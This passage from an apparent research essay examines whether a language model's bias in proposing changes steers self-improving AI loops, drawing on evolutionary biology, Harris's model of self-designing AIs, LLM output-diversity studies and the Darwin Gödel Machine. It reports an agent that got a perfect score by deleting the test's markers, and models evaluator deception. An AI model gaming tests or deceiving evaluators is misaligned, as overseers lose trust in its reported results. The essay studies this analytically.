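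Dolph Schluter's *Adaptive Radiation along Genetic Lines of Least Resistance* (1996) combined new data on threespine sticklebacks, a small fish, with published measurements from other vertebrates. Species had diverged mainly in the direction in which populations had the most genetic variation. This tendency remained visible for at least four million years, but it weakened with time since the species separated. Species that diverged in other directions did so more slowly. The weakening and the slower divergence both favour the view that such a bias delays evolution in other directions, though the delay here was very long.

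In fly wings, by contrast, the features that mutation altered most evolved fastest over 40 million years. Houle, Bolstad and colleagues, in *Mutation Predicts 40 Million Years of Fly Wing Evolution* (2017), measured more than 50,000 wings from fruit flies and their relatives. They compared how much new mutations altered the positions where wing veins meet, how much those positions varied within a species, and how fast they had evolved across the family. All three were strongly related.

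Rohner and Berger extended the comparison to another family of flies in *Developmental Bias Predicts 60 Million Years of Wing Shape Evolution* (2023). They measured the small random differences between a fly's left and right wings. Both wings have the same genes and grow in nearly the same conditions, so these differences show which shapes development produces most readily. They tended to resemble the changes in wing shape caused by mutations and the differences in wing shape between species.

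### Did the bias shape evolution, or did selection shape the bias?

Houle and colleagues found that fly wings had evolved far more slowly than the available variation would allow. This is a serious problem for the simplest interpretation, that mutation and development steered the wings' evolution. With so much variation, even the wings' least variable features had plenty of time to reach whatever shape selection favoured. A shortage of suitable mutations therefore can't easily explain the pattern, because if it had only delayed adaptation, the delay should have ended long ago.

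Usable mutations could still be in short supply if most of the mutations have harmful side effects elsewhere in the body. An experiment on fruit flies gives this idea some support. In *Complex Constraints on Allometry Revealed by Artificial Selection on the Wing of Drosophila melanogaster* (2015), Bolstad, Cassara and colleagues studied how wing shape changes with wing size, a relationship that is nearly the same in 111 species. They bred flies selectively for 26 generations and pushed the relationship to the edge of the range found in all those species, but it quickly went back when they stopped selecting. The flies clearly had the variation needed to change the relationship, so the researchers suspected that the new one had harmed some other trait.

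Houle and colleagues doubted that side effects could explain their results, because the few usable mutations would need to alter wings in the same pattern as the many harmful ones. Jiang and Zhang disagreed in *Fly Wing Evolution Explained by a Neutral Model with Mutational Pleiotropy* (2020). They proposed that selection removes most mutations because of their side effects, but that the exact positions of the veins don't affect fitness, within limits. In their model, the remaining mutations accumulate by chance, and the features that mutation alters most change fastest. They also argued that the relationship was less strictly proportional than Houle and colleagues had reported. If they are right, the bias did have a lasting effect on the wings, but in features under little selection, as the long-run formula would predict.

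Alternatively, selection may have shaped the bias. Suppose larger flies consistently need wings of a slightly different shape. Selection would then produce that difference between large and small species, and also favour ways of developing that adjust wing shape to size automatically. Development would come to produce variation in the directions that had been useful, so the bias would predict evolution even though it had not directed it. Schluter had already acknowledged that selection might have shaped both the variation within species and the differences between them.

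Rohner and Berger came to favour this explanation in *Macroevolution along Developmental Lines of Least Resistance in Fly Wings* (2025), which compared more than 900 kinds of fly over 185 million years. If hidden side effects made most wing variation unusable, flies with unusual wings should have been less fit, but they found no relationship between wing shape and fitness in 71 genetic lines of one species. They suggested that selection on how shape changes with size had influenced both development and the differences between species. This is an inference from a correlation, since nobody can repeat that evolution with a different developmental bias. But it makes the close agreement between variation and evolution in fly wings weaker evidence for steering than it first appears.

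Holstad, Voje and colleagues proposed another explanation in *Evolvability Predicts Macroevolution under Fluctuating Selection* (2024). Across many traits, in one dataset of fossils and another of living species, they found that traits with more heritable variation differed more between populations and, less strongly, between species. They suggested that the best value of a trait moves back and forth as the environment changes. Populations follow it closely in traits with plenty of heritable variation and lag behind in the others, so at any given moment the traits with more variation differ more from place to place.

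Under this explanation, less variable traits only respond more slowly, but they never catch up because the target keeps moving. The same could happen to a self-improving agent if its developers kept replacing the benchmark. Each new benchmark would reward the improvements that the language model proposes most readily, and the loop might never run on one benchmark long enough for other improvements to become necessary.

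## What changes when variants come from a trained model instead of copying errors?

The biological models assume that a mutation's chance of arising doesn't depend on whether it would help. Most also assume that each mutation is a small change, that later mutations can reverse it, that the mutation bias stays the same, and that a population has many independent chances to find an improvement. None of these assumptions fully holds when a language model proposes the changes. Some of these differences make steering more likely and others less likely.

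### Proposals that favour what works

How often a mutation arises in bacteria seems to have little to do with how useful it is. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* describes an experiment in which Maclean and colleagues adapted 284 cultures of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* to the antibiotic rifampicin. They measured mutation rates for eleven of the resistance mutations. The rates varied thirtyfold but didn't correlate with the mutations' benefits, and the two most common outcomes had only middling fitness.

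Unlike copying errors, a language model's proposals reflect its training code, much of which people kept because it worked. The model gives a high probability to changes that resemble past successes, so the changes it proposes are often useful. This is why a language model could repair five planted bugs in one step when 100,000 random edits could not.

To see how this affects the origin-fixation odds, suppose that two things determine how often the model proposes a change. One is habit, *h*, which reflects only how familiar the change is. The other is the model's estimate of the benefit, *ŝ*, which may differ from the true benefit, *s*. If the probability of a proposal is proportional to *h* × *ŝ*^*k*, where *k* is how strongly the estimate counts, the odds become:

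P(A first) / P(B first) = (*h*ᴀ / *h*ʙ) × (*ŝ*ᴀ / *ŝ*ʙ)^*k* × (*s*ᴀ / *s*ʙ)

When *k* is zero, the model proposes variants without regard to their benefit, as mutation does. In the earlier example, A arose nine times as often as B and was a third as beneficial, so the odds favoured A by 3 to 1. If the model's estimates are accurate, the odds are even when *k* is 1 (9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1) and favour B by 3 to 1 when *k* is 2.

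Accurate knowledge therefore acts like additional selection, which weakens the case that the model's bias steers self-improvement. If people have already found most of the good designs, a proposer biased toward human-like designs will end up in the same place as an unbiased one, only sooner.

But the model can estimate benefits accurately only if its training data contains the relevant evidence, and most of the evidence people have left is about designs they tried. Suppose that B is unlike anything in the data, and the model rates it a third as good as A when it is really three times as good. With *k* at 1, the odds are 9 × 3 × 1/3, or 9 to 1 in favour of A. With *k* at 2, they are 27 to 1, so relying more on the estimates makes the bias worse. Relying on the model's estimates therefore weakens steering among the kinds of design people have explored, but can strengthen it among the kinds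 they haven't, which include any departure from human-like design.

Even among familiar designs, how often a design is used is an imperfect guide to how well it works. *Instrumental succession* compares a language model's initial training to the inheritance of acquired characteristics, because habits of human communication become part of the model in proportion to how often people use them. Programmers repeat code for many reasons besides quality, such as compatibility with older systems or its appearance in a popular tutorial. In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) recorded 50,228 steps in which language models rewrote formulas meant to fit a dataset. The models tended to move towards certain formulas, but these did not necessarily fit the data better.

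The link between probability and benefit also makes steering harder to detect. Suppose habit has no effect on proposals, the estimates are accurate and *k* is 1. A change's benefit then affects its chance of adoption twice, once when the model proposes it and once when the test selects it. Adoptions would rise with the square of the proposal probability, which gives a mutation influence (β) of 2. In bacteria, a β near 1 was evidence that mutation had influenced adaptation. In an AI loop, a high β might only mean that the model tends to propose the changes that the test selects. To distinguish this from steering, researchers would have to measure the benefit of changes that the model seldom proposes.

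### Selection's push and the proposer's pull

A bias can also act on every generation of designs, including those that selection has already moved away from human work. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses a standard result from biology, the Price equation, to separate the two influences. For any measurable trait *z*, the change in its average over one generation is:

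change in average *z* = Cov(*f* / *f̄*, *z*) + average of (*z′* − *z*)

Here *f* is a design's fitness, *f̄* is the average fitness, and *z′* is the average trait value among the successors a design produces. The covariance measures how strongly selection favours designs with more of the trait. The second term is the average difference in the trait between successors and their parents, weighted by the parents' fitness.

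If the trait is fitness itself, the second term is usually negative in organisms, because most mutations are harmful. A model that has learned what works can make the term less negative or even positive, in which case designs improve before selection acts.

The trait could instead be a design's distance from human designs. As an invented example, suppose selection adds 2 points of distance each generation, and the model's proposals are on average 10% closer to human designs than their parents were. The population settles at a distance of 18, because selection takes it to 20 and the next proposals bring it back to 18. If the proposals were only 5% closer, it would settle at 38. The difference in the models' biases would therefore steer the population to lastingly different designs under the same selection. This effect depends on the model continuing to pull designs back toward human ones,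 and a model that followed the style of whatever design was in its prompt might not do that.

### Longer steps

A mutation usually changes a small part of an organism's DNA, whereas a language model can rewrite a whole program. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich give this as one reason AI development is unlike typical Darwinian evolution. They expect both human engineers and self-improving systems to make large leaps and wholesale replacements, because a designer with some understanding of a system can predict what a big change will do.

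Large steps weaken one of the main arguments for steering, which is that populations get stuck on local peaks. A model can make several changes at once without testing a worse design in between. In the earlier example of the coding agent with dozens of tools built around text patches, the model could propose the structural editor and rewrite all those tools in the same step.

However, the model is much more likely to take some long steps than others. Suppose a better design requires three edits that are useless separately, and each appears in one of every thousand proposals. If the model chose them independently, all three would appear together in one of every billion. If they form a well-known way of reorganising code, it might propose them as a unit in one of every hundred. An equally good reorganisation that nobody has used would not become more likely in this way. A long step away from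 one human-like design may therefore lead the loop to another human-like design.

### Steps that can't be retraced

The formula for long-run odds applies only if a population can go back as well as forward. Harris assumes that AI systems can't return to an earlier program, because the number of possible programs is so vast. In Harris's model, possible programs form a tree in which each program proposes its successors. Early choices then last unless another branch leads to something similar, so one-way steps strengthen the case that a model's bias steers self-improvement.

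Song and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a much smaller setting. In their formula-fitting task, the models' steps approximately satisfied what physicists call detailed balance: once the process settles down, moves from one formula to another are as frequent as moves back. If so, a single score for each formula should predict the ratio between the probabilities of moving in each direction between two formulas. The predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.92 with the measured ones, though the researchers fitted the scores to the same steps, which makes the match look better than it would on new data. But a word puzzle that needed no fitted scores gave a similar result. For 140 sets of three words, the model was about as likely to go round the set in one direction as in the other.

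If detailed balance holds and the loop can accept worse designs, the model's own preferences among designs replace mutation bias in the long-run formula. When the designs are short formulas, changes are easy to reverse. A coding agent with years of accumulated tools and data is probably closer to Harris's tree, although an archive of earlier versions gives it some way to return to them.

### What the proposer puts within reach

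In Harris's model, the probability that one program proposes another is an entry in a large table, **Q**. These probabilities follow from what the programs do when they run. People don't choose them, but they do control fitness, the amount of computing power they give to each program's successors.

A program's success depends on its descendants as well as its own fitness. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent. If *Z*(*s*) is the total size of a program's lineage after *s* generations, starting from one unit, the lineage exponent is:

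*g* = the limit of *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* grows

A lineage's exponent is the average factor by which it multiplies per generation in the long run. Suppose program X has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program Y has a fitness of 1.2 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. X's lineage triples in the first generation and then stops growing, so its exponent is 1. Y's lineage has an exponent of 1.5. It overtakes X's in the fourth generation and is about fifteen times as large by the tenth.

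A better design can lose in the same way if the proposer's edits break it too often. Suppose an unfamiliar design earns 10% more computing power than a familiar one, but only half of the model's edits leave it working, compared with 80% for the familiar design. If broken programs leave no successors, the unfamiliar lineage multiplies by 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 per generation and the familiar one by 0.8, so the familiar one takes over. Harris describes the biological counterpart, "survival of the flattest", in which a population does better on a low, broad fitness peak than on a high, narrow one because fewer of its mutations are harmful. In an AI loop, the breadth of a peak depends on the proposer, so a model that edits familiar code more reliably would give human-like designs broader peaks.

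Without further assumptions, fitness in this model can fall to zero, since nothing prevents each program from proposing a worse one. Harris therefore adds a condition called η-locking, which requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself. Harris proves that if the fitness of reachable programs also has an upper limit, the average fitness approaches the highest reachable value, *f**, and almost the entire population ends up close to it.

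The proof compares growth rates. For any level *a* just below *f**, locked copies with fitness above *a* multiply by more than *a* each generation, while the rest of the population multiplies by at most *a*. Most of the rest has a fitness of *a* or less. At least a fraction η of the successors of any fitter unlocked program join the locked group, so the remainder grow by a factor of at most (1 − η)*f**, which is below *a* if *a* is close enough to *f**. The fitter locked copies therefore take over for any such *a*.

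Under the theorem, a proposer's bias can do more than cause delay. A program is reachable only if a chain of proposals leads to it from the starting program and every program along the way receives some computing power. Two proposers can therefore have different values of *f** under the same fitness function if one of them never proposes a necessary step.

With any realistic budget, the programs a self-improvement loop can reach depend on which designs its proposer makes likely. Language models give almost every text some probability, so in principle they could all reach the same programs, and bias would only delay them. But the delay can be far longer than Harris's equations suggest, because the equations allow any fraction of a program to exist. Suppose a design is 10% fitter than all the others but has one chance in a trillion of appearing. In the equations, a trillionth of the population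 has it immediately, and its share catches up with the rest in under 300 generations. A real loop that tested a thousand programs per generation would take about a billion generations to produce the first copy.

The theorem also does not identify which designs reach the highest fitness. If a human-like program and a very strange one are equally fit, two loops could both approach *f** while their programs remain completely different. Harris acknowledges that the model leaves out merging and the reuse of earlier systems, which could make more designs reachable.

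### A bias that can change

A species' mutation bias can change, but often slowly, whereas any change to a coding agent's instructions or tools can alter what the model proposes next. Lineages can therefore differ in how well they propose, and Harris's lineage exponent is higher for those whose proposals succeed. Over many generations, selection could favour proposers without the original bias, which would weaken the case that this bias steers self-improvement.

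This requires the selection step to keep a better proposer until its advantage shows in the scores. Loops that select on current scores can easily eliminate it first. In the example of X and Y, a loop that compared scores after one generation and kept only the higher-scoring program would discard Y.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a stronger case for rapid change. They argued in PNAS in April 2026 that AI may soon become capable of open Darwinian evolution. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they expect several shortcuts that organisms mostly lack. AI systems can pass on what they learn to their successors, and can combine useful changes by merging models or swapping adapters, which are small modules that modify a model's behaviour. A language model can also work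 out what new function would help and look for code that provides it, which the researchers compare to bacteria acquiring resistance genes from other lineages. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, likewise contrasts improvement "by design" with waiting for random mutations.

If they are right, directed variation removes much of the delay that gives arrival bias its effect. A system that can identify what it lacks and obtain it doesn't have to wait for a rare improvement to arise by chance. Sharing across lineages also helps a loop recover from a poor early choice, because a tool that one lineage failed to invent can come from another. Both effects would weaken the case that the model's bias steers self-improvement.

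However, if people wrote most of the borrowed code, borrowing it makes agents more human-like even as it speeds them up. To identify a missing function, the model also needs some idea of what functions an agent could have, and that idea comes largely from human software. Directed variation is therefore best at removing biases between familiar solutions.

### More trials with the same mistakes

In a population of bacteria, copying errors arise separately in millions of cells. A self-improvement loop can ask a language model for thousands of candidates, but many may be nearly the same. In Song and colleagues' word puzzle, three models had to produce words whose letters added up to 100, counting A as 1 and Z as 26. In 20,000 attempts each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found only 5 different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 13, and GPT-5 Nano found 645.

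Repeated attempts can also share the same misunderstanding. Suppose that on half of all tasks a model proposes the necessary change 1% of the time, and on the other half it never does, because it has misread the problem. Its average rate is 0.5%. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, a thousand attempts would succeed 99% of the time. In fact, they succeed on only about half of the tasks, and further attempts barely help. Shared mistakes strengthen the case for steering, since they limit how far extra testing can cancel a bias. (A trained model does have one advantage here. More of its proposals work, so the same number of tests gives selection more useful candidates to compare.)

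Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, show how powerful extra candidates can be when they are independent and all point in the right direction. In their model, an agent's behaviour is a number between 0 and 1, and a change in the environment moves the best value from 0.40 to 0.60. Each generation, the agent produces *n* variants, and an evaluator keeps the one closest to the best value. The agent then learns, which closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap. The gap between the agent's behaviour and the best value shrinks as follows:

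new gap = (1 − λ) × (1 − ρ*U*) × old gap

Here *U* is the largest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1, and ρ is the largest fraction of the gap that a single variant can close. *U* averages 1/2 for one variant and 10/11 for ten, so each extra variant helps, but less than the one before.

Lo and Zhao simulated this with λ at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, in a population where one individual in 10,000 already had the best behaviour. They counted how many generations it took to eliminate 99% of the growth the population was losing:

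| Mechanism | Average number of generations |
|---|---|
| Natural selection alone | 145 |
| With inherited learning | 22 |
| With learning and one variant | 6.2 |
| With learning and ten variants | 3.9 |

With these settings, even an unlimited number of variants couldn't close more than 55% of the gap in one generation. The model also assumes that every variant moves towards the best value, but a biased proposer's variants might not. If they all moved towards familiar behaviour instead, generating more of them would only find the best familiar behaviour sooner.

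Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. Search and learning then bring the agent to that target as quickly as they would to the right one, and more variants bring it there faster. The agent's measured performance keeps improving while its real performance stays below the best possible. Their example is an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

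In their model, natural selection can eventually correct the error, because individuals with the truly best behaviour still leave more offspring. But this is slow when the target is only slightly wrong. If the evaluator aimed for 0.55, the best behaviour, 0.60, would have only about a sixteenth of the growth advantage it had over the original 0.40.

A wrong target comes from how variants are selected, not from how they are proposed. But when the same language model proposes changes and judges them, the same bias can affect both steps. If the model overrates familiar designs, those designs become the target, and a larger search reaches them sooner.

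Harris finds a similar danger when people judge the programs. In the case Harris considers, a program's computing power depends on its real ability plus its success at deceiving evaluators, and the two evolve independently. Under η-locking, if fitness has an upper limit, both ability and deception approach their highest reachable values. Harris suggests that automated tests would remove the specific reward for deceiving people, although programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

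### Is selection still the more important part?

Boudry and Friederich distinguish directed variation from guided selection and think guided selection matters more. Dog breeders, for example, did not control which mutations arose, but they chose which animals reproduced, and that was enough to produce both meek, obedient breeds and aggressive fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich expect selection to shape AI in the same way while people decide which systems to copy and develop. If AI systems took over those decisions, they could plan their own evolution, so selection could still be guided.

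This argument works well for traits that breeders can recognise and want to change, but less well for features of a program's internal design that a benchmark doesn't measure.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that human control faces a related problem because testing of increasingly complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that evaluators judge what a system does and can miss rare, catastrophic failures. Their concern is safety, but the same limit applies to human-like design, because guided selection can override the proposer's bias only in features that affect test results.

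## How strongly do language models repeat familiar forms when nothing selects among them?

In a working improvement loop, it is hard to tell whether a design became common because the model keeps proposing it or because it scores well. Biologists face the same problem when they measure mutation rates, since harmful mutations tend to disappear before anyone can count them. To solve it, they run mutation-accumulation experiments, in which they grow a colony from a single randomly chosen cell, pick a cell from that colony at random to start the next one, and repeat this many times. Unless a mutation is severely harmful, it survives or disappears by luck, so mutations accumulate in roughly the proportions in which they arise.

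The equivalent for a language model is to ask it to change a program, accept the change whether or not it helps, and repeat with the result. Only the model's bias in proposing changes then affects where the chain goes. The formula for long-run odds depends on how much time a process would spend on each design without selection, and such a chain provides that missing quantity.

Psychologists use similar chains, known as iterated learning, to measure people's priors, meaning what they expect before they see any evidence. Each person estimates something from a few examples, and the next person's examples come from that estimate. According to *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025), the estimates eventually follow the learners' shared prior if all the learners update their beliefs in the same way and draw their answers at random from those updated beliefs. *Eliciting the Priors of Large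 Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applies the method to language models. A model that always gives its most probable answer doesn't meet the random-draw condition. If it assigns 60% probability to one design and 40% to another, it will choose the first every time, and the chain will look narrower than the model's prior.

### Three hundred changes to a small program

Gurkan and colleagues ran chains of this kind in a small programming language for controlling a simulated agent on a grid. One program makes the agent turn left if a wall is ahead and otherwise move forward, then keep turning right until it faces a resource. The program's structural skeleton leaves the conditions and actions unspecified: if some condition holds, do one action, otherwise do another; then repeat an action while some condition holds. Changing "wall" to "hazard" gives a different program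 with the same skeleton, while putting a second "if" inside the original one gives a new skeleton.

Each chain consisted of 300 accepted changes, and the only requirement was that the result be a valid program. In the main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, made the changes. The researchers combined 50 differently worded instructions with three randomly generated starting programs to make 150 chains. For comparison, they ran another 150 chains with a classical mutation method that replaces a random part of the program with random code.

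Random mutation produced about 270 different programs and 143 different skeletons per chain. The language model's median chain had about 10 skeletons, and 87% of its chains had fewer than 20. The model typically produced a new skeleton about once in 30 steps, while random mutation did so about every other step. The model's programs varied more than their skeletons, but 71% of its chains had fewer than 100 different programs.

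Most chains produced nearly all their variety in the first 50 to 100 steps. After that, some alternated between two programs, while others stayed among a few similar programs for dozens of steps and then jumped to a different group. The alternation may have occurred because each request contained only the current program, so the model had no record of earlier ones. If the model tends to change left turns to right turns and right turns to left turns, a chain can alternate indefinitely. Showing the model an archive of earlier designs might prevent this, and so might selection.

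The comparison with random mutation is not entirely fair, because many of the instructions were to make small changes, whereas random mutation could replace almost the whole program in one step. But random mutation shows that many other structures can be reached in the language, so a shortage of possible programs can't explain the repetition.

### How much the instruction and the model matter

To see whether these results were stable, Gurkan and colleagues chose four instructions and ran each thirty times from the same starting program:

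| What the instruction asked for | Average number of programs | Average number of skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "Minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| A "slightly restructured" program | 44 | 16 |
| "A small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

The model matched random mutation almost exactly when given the most exploratory instruction, so it can produce varied structures, but most ways of asking for a change don't lead it to do so. The effect of an instruction is hard to guess. Starting from the smallest program, five instructions that asked for slight, minor or small changes produced four programs each, while one that asked for "minor but meaningful" changes produced 41. Asking for a change to the existing structure produced 28 programs, and asking for "structural changes" produced 124.

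The choice of model mattered at least as much. The researchers tested seven model configurations with the same four instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the least variety, with as few as six different programs and a single skeleton in 300 steps. GPT-5 Mini, when allowed to reason before answering, produced as many as 225 skeletons, well above the average for random mutation. The models ranked in much the same order whichever instruction they received. Reasoning increased variety in both models tested with and without it.

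These differences between models are less certain than the differences between instructions, because each combination of model and instruction had only one chain. Some models also needed many attempts to write a valid program, and correcting their errors may have added variety. All the models were small or are now fairly old. A self-improvement loop would normally use a stronger model that reasons before answering, which might repeat itself less than the typical chain here. The chains also used a small grid language. Models have been trained on far more Python or Java, and their habits in those languages may be stronger or different.

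### Staying put or being pulled in

A chain can have few forms because the model pulls every program towards a favourite form, or because it hardly changes the programs it receives. If selection had favoured an unusual design, the first kind of model would steer later versions towards familiar forms, while the second would preserve the design.

Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have hardly changed the program in its least varied chain. The counts appear to include the starting program, since the most varied chain had 301 programs after 300 changes. If so, a chain with one skeleton kept the skeleton it started with, which came from a random generator, not from a person or a language model. Gurkan and colleagues counted forms within each chain, so their figures don't show whether chains with different starting programs ended up alike.

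Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, tested this more directly with ordinary code. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rewrite 230 Java files five times, asking each time for more readable code. The model left 45% of the lines unchanged in the first round and 92% in the fifth. The researchers also made two altered copies of each file, one with meaningless names and comments and one with no comments at all. All three versions ended up with similar outlines, growing on average from about 56 lines of code to 73 and from about three methods (named blocks of code) to six.

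The versions converged only partly. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the original files and the copies without comments started at 0.98 and ended at about 0.87, so rewriting made them less alike. The other pairs rose only from 0.85 to 0.87. The instruction also gave the model a goal, so it may have stopped making changes because it judged the code readable enough. When the researchers asked it to concentrate on names, it kept renaming things, and in late rounds renaming still changed about a fifth of the lines in the original files.

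In a related experiment, *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) repeatedly prompted a model to fix bugs in code, including code that was already correct. The model often reached a version that it left unchanged, or cycled through a loop of versions. The researchers hypothesize that a model often favors just one of the many correct ways to write a piece of code, and switches to it when allowed to rewrite everything. However, the model always gave its most probable output in these runs, which makes loops much more likely because the process must repeat itself once it returns to an earlier version.

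Chains of paraphrases behave similarly. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), models rephrased a text, then rephrased the result, for fifteen rounds. The wording soon began to alternate, with each version resembling the one two rounds earlier. With GPT-4o, versions two rounds apart differed by an average of only 0.19, where 0 means identical. The alternation continued when four models took turns, which suggests that they shared some preferences. But the researchers generated ten paraphrases each round and kept the most probable, so the model's preferences acted as a kind of selection. Choosing one of the ten at random weakened the cycle. A paraphrase also has to keep the original meaning, which leaves fewer options than an unrestricted change to a program.

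The strongest evidence that different starting points lead to similar results comes from image generation. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had one model draw a picture from a description and another describe the picture in at most 50 words. The new description was then used for the next picture, for 100 rounds. They started with 100 deliberately varied descriptions and ran each at seven levels of randomness, for a total of 700 chains. One chain began with a prime minister studying strategy documents and ended with a luxurious red room. The final descriptions fell into twelve groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors.

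The number twelve is not very precise, because it came from a rule of thumb for choosing how many groups to divide the data into, and the same rule gave more groups when the researchers analysed each level of randomness separately. The 50-word limit also discards most of a picture's details every round, so the models have to fill them in again. Still, chains with unrelated starting points arrived at recognisably similar scenes, as they would if the models were biased towards certain scenes. Hintze and colleagues compare this to chains of people learning mathematical relationships from each other, which tend to end with a rising straight line whatever relationship they began with.

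### How alike are different models?

Swapping one model for another, as Li did in replacing Claude with Codex, tests a bias only if the two models don't share it. If they do, the swap also can't provide the designs that the bias leads both models to neglect.

The best-known evidence for a shared bias is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), in which 25 models each gave 50 answers to each of a set of open-ended requests. The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight different models on average. They would have come from only one or two if each model's answers mostly resembled only its own.

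Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this work exaggerates the problem. It counted two answers as convergent when their similarity score exceeded 0.8, and compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also exceeded 0.8. Much of the apparent agreement therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, because the original pairs exceeded the threshold two to three times as often. When the researchers asked fifteen newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, though time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tried.

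Schaeffer and colleagues also pointed out that the original work had no human answers for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) provides some. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from one model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. Using different models instead of one therefore closed about half of the gap in similarity between one model and a group of people. The human figure is rough because there were only about three people per comparison.

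For computer programs, the most useful comparison is *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026), which had 24 models each write 50 solutions to each of 1,000 programming-contest problems and compared these with about 26 human solutions per problem. It used the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different solutions a set contains. A set split evenly between two completely different methods would score 2, whatever its size. The human solutions scored 14.27, while those from the most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84, about a third as much.

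Each human solution may come from a different person, so a group of models is a fairer comparison than one model. But pooling the solutions of all 24 models gave less variety than using the best technique for increasing variety on a single model, because the models tended towards the same approaches. The techniques included asking a model for a solution unlike its earlier ones, and the best one brought a single model to about 70% of human diversity. The exact figures depend on an automatic measure of program similarity, which agreed only moderately well with the judgements of larger models.

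Models do differ noticeably in how they write code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared the structure of programs written for the same task and found that, in every programming language tested, programs from the same model were substantially more alike than programs from different models. This is compatible with what Jangra and Muresan found about pooling, because two programs with different structures can still use the same algorithm. Conversely, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) reports that the code people submit has become more alike in syntax, while their approaches to problems remain diverse.

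Replacing the language model that proposes variants with another changes the style of the code considerably, but different models tend to propose the same algorithms. So if an experiment swaps models and finds the same outcome, that is only weak evidence against steering, particularly when the outcome is which algorithm the loop adopts.

### Narrow proposals and human-like proposals

Most of the experiments above measure only how narrow a model's proposals are, not how human-like. The two can differ, since a model that turned every program into the same strange code would be narrow without being human-like, and one that proposed every kind of program people have ever written would be human-like without being narrow. Gurkan and colleagues, for example, never compared their programs with human ones, and hardly any human programs exist in their grid language.

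Jangra and Muresan's work comes closest to measuring both how narrow models' choices are and how closely they resemble people's. The models used a narrower range of algorithms than people did, and systematically favoured the approaches that were more popular with people. They could still use some rarer methods when given more guidance. When the researchers specified the techniques and data structures that two different human solutions used, models could write solutions of both kinds, though their solutions remained less varied overall than people's.

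In style, models are much less like people. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected 787,562 functions that people had written in Python, Java and C, and had three families of models write their own versions from the short descriptions that accompanied the originals. The models' versions had roughly half as many lines and half as many branches. In a statistical analysis of style, they resembled one another and were distinct from the human code. Some of this difference may come from the task, because a function in a real project often contains checks that somebody added after a failure, and a short description wouldn't mention them.

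Peitek and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their Java files came from a teaching collection and already followed good practice, but GPT-5.1 still changed more than half the lines in the first round. It removed nearly all the comments within the code and split the work into more methods. The researchers suggest that the model's standard for good code may not fully match human convention. Even without selection, a loop could therefore drift away from human style while still using the algorithms that people use most.

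Whether a model pulls an unusual design back towards human ones may depend on what its prompt contains. In *code_transformed* (2025), models wrote code quite unlike human code when given only a problem description, but closely imitated a human solution when given one as well. An improvement loop always includes the current design in the prompt. If models imitate unfamiliar designs as readily as human ones, the pull could be weak, as it apparently was when Claude Sonnet 4 kept a random skeleton for 300 steps. But GPT-5.1 gave sensible names to the variables in Peitek and colleagues' altered files, which shows a clear pull towards ordinary practice, at least in naming.

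No published experiment seems to have measured this pull over a long chain of changes without selection. Such an experiment would need an ordinary programming language, a large collection of human solutions to the same problems, and two kinds of starting program, some typical of human code and others that work but are very strange. If the strange programs steadily became more like the human collection, the model would be pulling designs back towards human ones, and the rate would be the average change per generation needed for Harris's equation. If they stayed equally strange while the number of different skeletons remained small, the model's proposals would be narrow but not biased towards human designs.

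## Does selection move model-driven search away from familiar designs?

Even if a language model mostly proposes familiar changes, selection could still produce an unusual design from its few unusual proposals. The model would have to propose an unusual change that scores well and leaves room for further improvement. When the model's weights are frozen, any lasting move away from human designs has to come from selection and from how each newly kept design changes what the model proposes next.

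### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible for most real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

The system starts with one coding agent, which has a tool for running shell commands and one for viewing, creating and overwriting files. In each cycle, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, then describes one general improvement. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes that change to a copy of its own code. The new agent then attempts 10 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 more if it can still edit code, and another 140 if it ranks among the best.

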